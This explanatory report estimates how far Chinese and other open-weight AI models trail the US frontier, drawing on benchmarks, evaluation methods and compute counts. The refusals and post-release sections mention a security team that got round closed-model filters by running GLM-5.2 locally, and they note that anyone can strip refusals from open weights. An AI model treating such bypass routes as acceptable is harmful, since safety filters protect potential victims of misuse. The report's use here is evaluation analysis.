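Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of them, and Opus 4.8 on 30. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work. As scaling01 notes, none covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

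The broad indexes give estimates in between. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. Converting those ages to months gives an estimated lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, which gives more weight to mathematics, K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, for an estimated lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

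scaling01 had to calculate that ECI score from the few results available in the first days, and got 155.5. Epoch AI later scored K3 at 157.3, and this is most of the reason why its trend line gives a lag of five months and scaling01's gives six. Estimates made in the week of a release can easily be a month out.

The estimated lag can depend on which index is used, even when the same firm publishes both. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from version to version, so scores from different dates are not comparable. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 55 in June, and the much newer Fable 5.1 scored 53 in October. Raschka therefore used the firm's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. On that index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, about twice the lag on the Intelligence Index. The roughly eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its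 weights explain only a small part of the difference.

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when it became available through Moonshot's API on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 each scored 53. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro only tied with Fable 5.1, which was then 52 days old, so even the less favourable index gives a lag of under two months on that day.

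An earlier Moonshot model shows the effect of the mix in the other direction. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored 145 on the ECI and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 143, a difference within the margin of error. But CAISI found K2 Thinking weaker than Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering done as an agent, so on those skills it was more than five months behind.

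The publications listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page show a similar spread. The lag was three or four months on the ECI, but in autumn 2026 it was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking. The hacking lag looks large on other tests too. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of software exploits, while leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

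Chinese models look closest on coding, web design and everyday agent work, which have many public benchmarks and obvious customers. They look furthest behind on hacking, hard mathematics and unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. An index that gives more weight to the first group will produce a shorter lag than one that favors the second, and neither weighting is wrong in itself.

### Saturated tests and the direction of the trend

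A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. In a simple average, saturated tests pull the follower's score toward the leader's and shorten the estimated lag. CAISI's and Epoch AI's statistical methods reduce the problem, but they can't detect a difference that the tests don't measure.

Cloutier and colleagues try to avoid saturation by dividing the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In each era, they scale every test so the best score is 100, average the results, and measure how long open-weight models took to overtake the first important closed model. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the agent era, which they date from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

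The halving depends on which model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship at the time and scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it, which is less than a third shorter than the earlier 8.5 months. Passing the first model of an era is a modest target, since the leaders have usually released better models by then. But the method is also demanding, because an open-weight model has to match the closed one's average across several tests. The comparison of 17 benchmarks counted each score on each test separately, which is why o1-preview's lead was 4.3 months there and 8.5 months here.

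The estimates disagree about both the length of the lag and whether it is growing. The SemiAnalysis figures show it shrinking, the 17 benchmarks show it growing since early 2025, and Brand and Lambert read the ECI as showing that it has stayed between three and seven months since R1. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate near the low end of that range. Because there are so few major releases a year, one strong model such as R1 or K3 can set the apparent trend for months.

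### Models that outsiders haven't seen

American companies may wait longer than Chinese companies to release finished models, which would make the measured lag too short. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the real gap. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also calculate a 114-day wait from the end of Claude Mythos's training to Fable 5, assuming that training finished in mid-February 2026.

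If the first American model to match a Chinese one was released 114 days after its main training run ended, and the Chinese model 30 days after its own, correcting for these delays would increase a three-month lag to nearly six months. The correction should probably be smaller, because developers often keep improving a model between the main training run and release.

An unreleased model far above the follower's present level does not affect the backward-looking lag, but it does lengthen the forward-looking lag because the follower has further to go. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group in April, would have scored about 161 on the ECI by scaling01's estimate. Including it did not change K3's backward-looking lag because K3 was nowhere near that score. Evidence that OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Pro, or something equally good, well before March would change that lag.

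Chinese companies' unreleased models bias the figure in the opposite direction, because if a company had finished a better model and kept it private, China's true lag would be shorter than the published one. Measuring from the release of weights also lengthens the published lag, but by less. For K3.1 Pro, it added 12 days. The size of the net bias is unknown. Most of the evidence suggests that the published lags are somewhat too short, but it consists of a few dates and some informed guesses.

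Cloutier and colleagues point out that American release delays are not new, so they can't easily explain why the catch-up time has fallen. If anything, the wait was longer for GPT-4 than for Mythos, and a shorter American delay makes the measured lag longer.

### Other countries

For countries other than the United States and China, estimates in months are scarce. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3 from May 2025 scored within a point of Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so France was at least six and a half months behind the United States. It was also more than three months behind China, since DeepSeek-R1 had scored four points higher in January 2025. The margin of error on Mistral's score is wide, from 124.9 to 136.5, and newer French models could have changed these gaps. Britain is an odd case because Epoch AI credits Google DeepMind's Gemini models to both the United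 States and the United Kingdom. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists early 2026 releases from Cohere in Canada and Sarvam in India but doesn't measure a lag for them. None of the estimates in the table covers LG's EXAONE models from South Korea or the Falcon series from Abu Dhabi. A country with no leading developer can still download the best open weights on the day they come out, so its companies may lag much less in the AI they can use than in the AI they can build.

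## How much does the way a model is tested change the answer?

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement about China's lag, but a model can also get different scores on the same benchmark. In July 2026 CAISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test with 41 tasks. Six days later UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that gives GLM-5.2 24% and K3 32%. K3's lead is therefore eight or eleven points, depending on which GLM-5.2 score is used. Neither document explains why the two GLM-5.2 scores differ, and the difference is about twice as large as chance would usually produce.

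Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it. Testers write the prompt, choose the tools, limit how much text the model can process, decide how many attempts it gets and sometimes train it further. A score reflects both the model and these choices, but the choices change the measured lag between countries only if they help one country's models more than the other's.

### Prompts and agent software

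CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on three mathematics contests using Z.ai's recommended prompt, which tells the model to give an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score. With this prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 96% and 99%, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

Near the top of the scale, a few percentage points matter a lot. A drop from 97% to 90% cuts a model's odds of solving a problem by a factor of 3.6, or about 220 points on CAISI's ability scale. That is nearly four months of progress at the American frontier's recent pace, though the effect on the overall lag would be smaller because mathematics is only one of four domains in CAISI's July assessment. Testing a new model with prompts developed for other models can understate its ability, and the new model is often Chinese when the testers are American or British. CAISI avoided this problem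 by using Z.ai's own prompt.

In many benchmarks the model works as an agent, running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A separate program, called a harness or scaffold, passes the commands and results back and forth. CAISI used the same simple harness for every model, with an adapted version for ExploitBench. That stops any developer from getting special help, but it can still favor one side, because some models need a good harness more than others. It also lowers scores in general. CAISI says its results on the software test SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limits.

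After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding software bugs, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. The other open-weight models trailed on the harder programs, but much of the apparent gap came from the harness, the software around the model, and a good harness closed most of it.

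The finding covers one skill, and Opus was no longer Anthropic's strongest model once Mythos Preview existed. A better harness might also have helped Mythos Preview, so catching up with Opus this way doesn't show that the gap to the frontier shrank.

Comparisons go wrong when only one model's test setup gets extra work. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes an independent researcher who got 90.0% on SWE-Bench Verified from Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on a desktop computer, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 has a published score of 79.6%. But even Mythos Preview scored only 89.6% in CAISI's simple harness, and Qwen3.6-27B is certainly not as capable as Mythos, so its 90% mostly shows how much a good setup can raise a score on a public test. Sukhareva also notes that models like this can beat Claude on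 benchmarks without feeling better to the developers who use them.

### Token budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent that reaches its token limit fails the task, even if it was making progress. CAISI set the limit at 1 million weighted tokens per task on its hardest agent tests, other than ExploitBench, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

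An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so its total input is far larger than its unique input. For example, an agent might write 300,000 tokens and read 1 million unique tokens, with rereading bringing its total input to 20 million. It has then used 930,000 weighted tokens (300,000 for output, 230,000 for unique input and 400,000 for total input) and is almost out of budget.

The effect of a token limit also depends on the harness. Raschka's *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses* found that Claude Code seemed to use twice as many tokens as OpenAI's Codex, so the same limit could stop Claude Code much earlier.

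The clearest measurement of a budget's effect comes from Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney. It used a method from the evaluation group METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the study used 291 tasks from seven hacking benchmarks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. The length of task that the best models complete half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, reaching 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. Z.ai's GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, the same length as one doubling.

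Those results used a budget of 2 million tokens per task. With 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the study's rate of progress, new models would take about ten months to achieve the same 3.4-fold increase, or almost two doublings. That is longer than nearly every published estimate of China's lag.

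The 10.5 hours is a rough figure. In *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, a funding appeal from Lyptus Research, founder Sean Peters said the tasks would certainly be too easy at higher token budgets. If GLM-5 gained as much from the extra tokens, the open-weight lag would stay the same, so the result doesn't show that the lag is really ten months longer.

Some evidence suggests that the leading models gain more from extra computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models from August 2024 to February 2026, found that performance improved by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power per task, with no sign of leveling off. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Without the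 limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. It also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. A low limit therefore probably understates the leading models' abilities most and makes the lag look too short.

The way a model is tested doesn't always change the answer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with an older closed one. The matches stayed the same when AISI repeated the comparison with a wider set of tasks and 50 million tokens per task, 20 times its usual limit.

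### Number of attempts

Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, lists single attempts as a weakness of his earlier work on hacking tests. Agents' results vary between attempts, so one attempt is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed. AISI gives models five attempts at each short task and ten at its long simulated attacks.

A tester with several attempts can report either the average result or the best one, and the choice affects the gap. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so six or seven times. Suppose the true success rates are 10% and 60%, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success in a single attempt:

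| Attempts | Success rate 10% | Success rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 27% | 94% |
| 10 | 65% | more than 99% |

Allowing more attempts helps the weaker model catch up, especially if that model is cheap to run. AISI estimated that one run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore costs about as much as 71 runs of V4 Pro.

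However, retrying doesn't help with tasks that a model can't do at all. K3 didn't achieve the most serious type of exploit on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so on about 20. Failed attempts also have no consequences in AISI's simulated network, which has no active defenders, but they could alert the victim in a real one.

### Numerical precision and servers

Rounding a model's weights to fewer digits saves memory and money but can make the model worse. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the original 16-bit one because Z.ai's own service seems to use 8 bits. In outside tests, rounding mostly hurts open-weight models, since closed models run on servers that their developers or business partners manage.

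CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, as it had done with V4 Pro, and warns that tests through the developers' services could give different results. This time it checked the installation against the developer's published scores on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, as well as on GPQA-Diamond. These checks would catch a badly broken installation but not a small loss of quality, because CAISI's standard error on GPQA-Diamond was two percentage points and short questions don't reveal errors that build up over hundreds of agent steps.

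The way a model is hosted can also limit which tests evaluators can run. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 for this reason.

### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that offer closed models often add separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those filters off, although the public versions have them on. It left every model's trained refusals in place. These refusals had little effect on the Chinese models' results, as GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks in a separate test of safeguards.

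Turning the filters off raises the American scores on hacking tests and lengthens the measured lag. This is the right choice for estimating what American developers or the US government can do with their models. Leaving the filters on would be better for estimating what an ordinary customer can do, and would shorten the lag or perhaps even reverse it.

Willison quotes a security team that was investigating a break-in and first sent the attack logs to closed frontier models. The providers' filters blocked the requests, so the team ran the lower-scoring GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and that worked.

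### Improvements after release

A test on release day can miss much of what people will later get out of an open-weight model. Users of either kind of model can write better prompts and harnesses, but a closed model's developer decides whether and how users can train it further. Anyone with enough computing power can continue training an open-weight model, remove its refusals and keep the result for good.

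GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a base model, so comparing them shows how much further training can add. Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 did best of the open-weight models and concluded that later training mattered more than the model's architecture. Z.ai did that training, so the comparison doesn't show that outsiders could do as well. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) argues that attackers can considerably improve a model's hacking ability with limited computing power, partly because it is often easy to check whether an attack worked, which helps them improve the model by trial and error. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that vulnerability researchers are also getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even ones that trail the frontier.

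AISI did no special elicitation for open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly. It has also seen a closed model improve after its first test, when a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic can decide who gets an improved Mythos, but an open-weight model could become dangerous months after its release, with no new release to prompt another test.

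### What a fair comparison would fix in advance

CAISI already chooses its benchmarks before seeing the results and controls the token budget and harness. Gradient's *open vs closed model gap revisited*, from a venture capital firm, argues that a fair comparison needs one harness for all models and private tests. Iozzo's results suggest that a single harness isn't enough, because it can hide a gap that better software would close or create one that it would remove. Before testing, evaluators comparing countries should decide on:

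- the benchmarks, the scoring method and the rule for calling two models equal
- a common harness and the best available one for each model, with the same amount of expert time spent on tuning each model
- several token budgets, so that readers can see whether the gap grows as spending rises
- the number of attempts, and whether the average or the best result counts
- the numerical precision and the servers
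- whether filters are on or off, with separate results for each if the tests involve hacking or biology
- a date for testing the open-weight models again, and a budget for training them further.

More thorough testing costs far more. AISI's standard set of short hacking tasks allows up to 875 million tokens per model (70 tasks × 5 attempts × 2.5 million), which would cost about $740 at the price of its Opus runs. Running its full set of 96 tasks five times with 50 million tokens per attempt could cost about $20,000. Testing ten models this way on a single skill, each with two harnesses, could cost about $400,000, excluding staff.

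Human experts add to the cost of testing. Lyptus Research had $73,000 in grants and overspent. It outlined a six-month budget of $600,000 for its next projects, including $150,000 for access to models and $150,000 for human experts. Peters said this would be enough to test models with adequate token budgets.

Thorough testing also takes time, so the lag can change before the results come out. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after the model's release and a day after Moonshot launched the stronger Kimi K3.

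## What does the gap in computing power say about the gap in capability?

Analysts can estimate the lag from computing power, or compute, without using benchmarks. Developers have improved their models largely by training them with more compute every year. If the leader's compute grows at a steady rate, analysts can use the follower's current total to calculate when the leader had the same amount. The method's weak point is that no reliable count of China's chips exists, so analysts piece together a total from sales estimates, customs data and satellite images.

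### Counting a country's chips

Analysts convert different chips into one unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as Epoch AI does. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 H100s, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 each equal about 2.5.

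Peak speed leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, and Chinese chips are weaker on all of these. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Huawei's 910C reached only about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's testing, and that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Measuring compute in H100 equivalents (H100e) therefore makes China look somewhat better equipped for training than it is.

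Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's stock of computing power at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, a ratio of five to one. The database can include only known clusters.

Many of China's chips came legally from Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates of about a million in 2024, most of which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips that year.

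Huawei's sales are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Each 910C contains two 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so these chips needed about 2.4 million dies. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million for Huawei, which ordered them through another Chinese company in breach of the export controls. In principle, TSMC could have made every die in the chips Huawei sold.

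Huawei currently produces far less AI compute than American companies, but estimates of the gap vary. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a 2026 estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei and 6.89 million from the United States, which is 43 to 111 times as much. The second gap is larger partly because it covers all American production. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, so a 25-fold gap with Nvidia is roughly a 40-fold gap with all American designers. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory an AI chip needs beside it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in this memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to widen its lead in computing per gigabyte.

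Smuggled chips are the largest unknown. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Customs records offer one clue, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the flow at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and perhaps twice that including its share of the server's power, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about a million H100s, in the upper half of Epoch AI's range.

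Counts of chips inside China also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post story, gives this rented capacity as the equivalent of 1 million H100s for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, although a new US rule on remote access could reduce that.

Company spending is only a rough check on the gap in computing power. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion for a single year. That is 37 times Alibaba's yearly average, but the ratio compares four companies with one, and the money also pays for buildings and power.

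The United States had about six times as much compute as China on the central estimates, and between four and eight times across the range. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025, with 1.3 million from other sources. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates to that 1.3 million gives totals of 1.6 and 2.9 million. The United States had three-quarters of the world's 17.1 million H100e, or 12.8 million.

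Published ratios for late 2026 are slightly higher. Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one. Most estimates for chips inside each country fall between five and nine to one. Counting a million rented H100 equivalents as Chinese would lower the central figure from six to about four.

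### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Analysts can use satellite images to check such totals one building at a time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes one of them in detail, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI sites in China.

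Cottier and Bye first estimated how much power the buildings can handle from the type, size and number of their cooling units, since computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They left out the north zone because it has few cooling towers, and AI servers are usually more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. Four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers.

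They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. Moving fan blades leave colored traces in some satellite images, and one image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. Three buildings were running by August 2026, and the researchers expect the fourth to start by December.

Estimating the number of chips from the buildings' power requires knowing how full the buildings are and which chips they contain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that equipment fills about 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the surrounding district, which puts the three running buildings at 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye assume that each building contains the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. That gives 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, equivalent in total to 81,000 H100s.

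The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper bound is about four times the lower, even though the site was studied building by building. The central figure is at least plausible, since it would mean that Horinger had taken about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold.

The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, or 8 to 31 times given the uncertainty about Horinger. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of that size would hold about 250,000 H100e, an eighth or less of China's stock, so most Chinese compute is probably in smaller data centers.

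According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. At that pace, a 14-fold gap is 3.8 doublings, or nearly 27 months, so Horinger is about as big now as the world's largest AI data center was in the summer of 2024. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e at Horinger by early 2028. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site will have about 35 times as much by then.

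### Countries, companies and training runs

None of the published capability lags is close to 27 months. One reason is that a single company trains each model, usually on some of its chips for part of a year, and that company may have only a small part of its country's compute. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, a tenth of the world's stock.

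OpenAI's total is also nearly as large as the 2 million in all of China. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't. On these figures, a pooled Chinese project would have had about as much compute as OpenAI.

Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, a much smaller gap than the ninefold national one. The gap is far wider for smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

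Estimates for single training runs are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI has not published a figure for o1, but Epoch guesses that it used 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the extra training took relatively few operations.

### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's compute has been growing by a factor of g each year. Going back L years divides the leader's compute by g^L. The leader had the follower's present amount when g^L was equal to R, so

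lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute is a lag of about 20 months. If compute grew fivefold a year, the lag would be about 17 months.

The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so the growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for training runs may be too high for the last year or two. At 3.3-fold a year,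 a tenfold gap in computing power is a lag of 23 months.

The formula so far ignores algorithms. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute, so a better measure is effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, a common assumption, and every improvement spreads at once. The leader and follower then use equally efficient algorithms, so the ratio of their effective compute is still R. But the leader's effective compute has been growing 12.3-fold a year (4.1 × 3), so a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of only 11 months. The leader had the same effective compute 11 months ago as the follower has today, because it used 2.7 times as much compute with algorithms that were 2.7 times less efficient.

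Algorithms probably don't spread at once. If the follower gets each improvement d years late, and a is the yearly improvement in efficiency, then

lag in years = (ln(R) + d × ln(a)) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

If the follower gets new algorithms six months late, a tenfold gap in compute means a lag of 14 months. If its algorithms are as old as its capabilities, the lag is 20 months, the same as when only compute is counted. The two columns of lags below are for a follower that gets new algorithms immediately and for one whose algorithms are as old as its capabilities.

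| Comparison | Ratio | Lag if algorithms spread at once | Lag if algorithms are equally late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading developer in each country (Parrack) | 3.5 | 6 months | 11 months |
| National stock, low | 5 | 8 months | 14 months |
| National stock, high | 9 | 11 months | 19 months |
| Training runs of o1 and R1 | 10 | 11 months | 20 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 13 months | 22 months |

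The estimated lag is not very sensitive to errors in the ratio. Doubling the ratio adds a little over three months if algorithms spread immediately and about six months if they arrive as late as computing power does. For most ratios in the table, the assumption about algorithms changes the lag more than doubling the ratio does.

These are backward-looking lags. The forward-looking lag uses the follower's growth rate instead of the leader's. If Chinese compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms still spread immediately, China would need 14 months to make up a tenfold gap.

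### Why the measured lag is shorter

Epoch AI's benchmark data put China seven months behind on average. If effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, a 4.3-fold compute gap would produce that lag. If the real gap is tenfold, something else has made up the remaining factor of 2.3. On the same assumptions, the three-month lag that Raschka found for open-weight models in December leaves a factor of more than five to explain.

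Other estimates of the gap in computing power predict lags close to the measured ones, so there may be no shortfall to explain. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 predicts a lag of six months, slightly less than the measured average. A national gap of five to nine times predicts eight to eleven months if algorithms spread at once, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests. The measured lag falls far short of the predicted one only if the gap is tenfold, algorithms spread slowly, or the lag is measured on the benchmarks that most favor Chinese models.

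Epoch AI doubts that compute-poor developers can close a tenfold compute gap through their own ingenuity. A shortage pushes them to economize, but the largest share of AI companies' compute spending goes to experiments, so companies with more compute can test more ideas. OpenAI and Google produced modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Copying those ideas helps, but a follower who learned a new method on the day of a rival's release would still need a training run of perhaps three months to use it. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap, which is about the size of the actual shortfall, by a factor of several without closing it. That guess depends on a few experiments with mostly small models.

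R1 and o1 are one of the few pairs of models for which estimates of training compute exist. By these estimates, o1 used ten times as much compute as R1, which implies a lag of at least 11 months. R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months and passed it on the average of several tests after 8.5 months. If OpenAI used only half as much compute for o1 as Epoch AI guesses, the expected lag falls to eight months, close to the 8.5 months R1 took to pass o1-preview on average.

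The formula also assumes that more compute means a better model, which isn't always true. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and suspects the same of ByteDance's Doubao Pro. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The ratio between two countries' largest training runs can therefore be a poor measure of the gap between their best models.

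The history since 2023 isn't enough to tell how well the formula works. The gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown somewhat, while the capability lag has stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the lag held steady because the gap in total compute budgets, which include experiments, hasn't changed much, but it doesn't have enough data on those budgets to check.

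### Experiments and deployment

Compute also affects how quickly a developer finds new ideas. Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times as much compute might make research 1.9 times as fast, because a developer can run more experiments in parallel and, increasingly, more AI systems that do research. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute advantage. If the same rule held for a ninefold advantage, research would be three times as fast.

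A leader doing research at 1.9 times the follower's pace would gain almost 11 months on the follower every year. The measured lag has grown by far less than that, so either followers have copied most of what the leaders found, or the speedup has been much smaller so far. Parrack's argument is mainly about what happens as AI takes over more of the research, so it may describe the coming years better than the past ones.

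The rest of a country's compute runs the models. With a ninefold advantage, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good. Parrack calculates that if China spent half its compute on research and one American developer matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment as China (8.5 against 0.5, in units of China's total compute). If four American developers each matched it, the United States would have 14 times as much.

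## How much cheaper and faster is imitation than invention?

Followers can make up for scarce computing power partly by copying, so the length of their lag depends on how much time and money copying saves. Economists measured these savings in older industries decades before large language models existed. The first study to do so found that copying a new product cost about two-thirds as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. The savings varied widely, though, and about one in seven products cost at least as much to copy as to create.

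### The 48 products

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, published the study in 1981 with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They chose companies more or less at random from the major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, then chose 48 of those companies' recently introduced products in the same way.

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* defines imitation cost as everything a rival spent to develop and launch its own version: applied research, product specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of production and marketing. This cost also included inventing around any patent on the original. Imitation time ran from the start of the rival's applied research, if it did any, to the day its version went on sale. The innovating companies supplied the figures for the cost and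 development time of the originals.

The imitation cost ratio, which is the imitator's cost divided by the innovator's, averaged 0.65, and the equivalent ratio for time averaged 0.70. At those averages, a rival could copy a product that took $10 million and four years to create for $6.5 million in 2.8 years. But the cost ratio was below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half of the products, and the time ratio was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half. Products that were relatively expensive to copy also tended to take relatively long.

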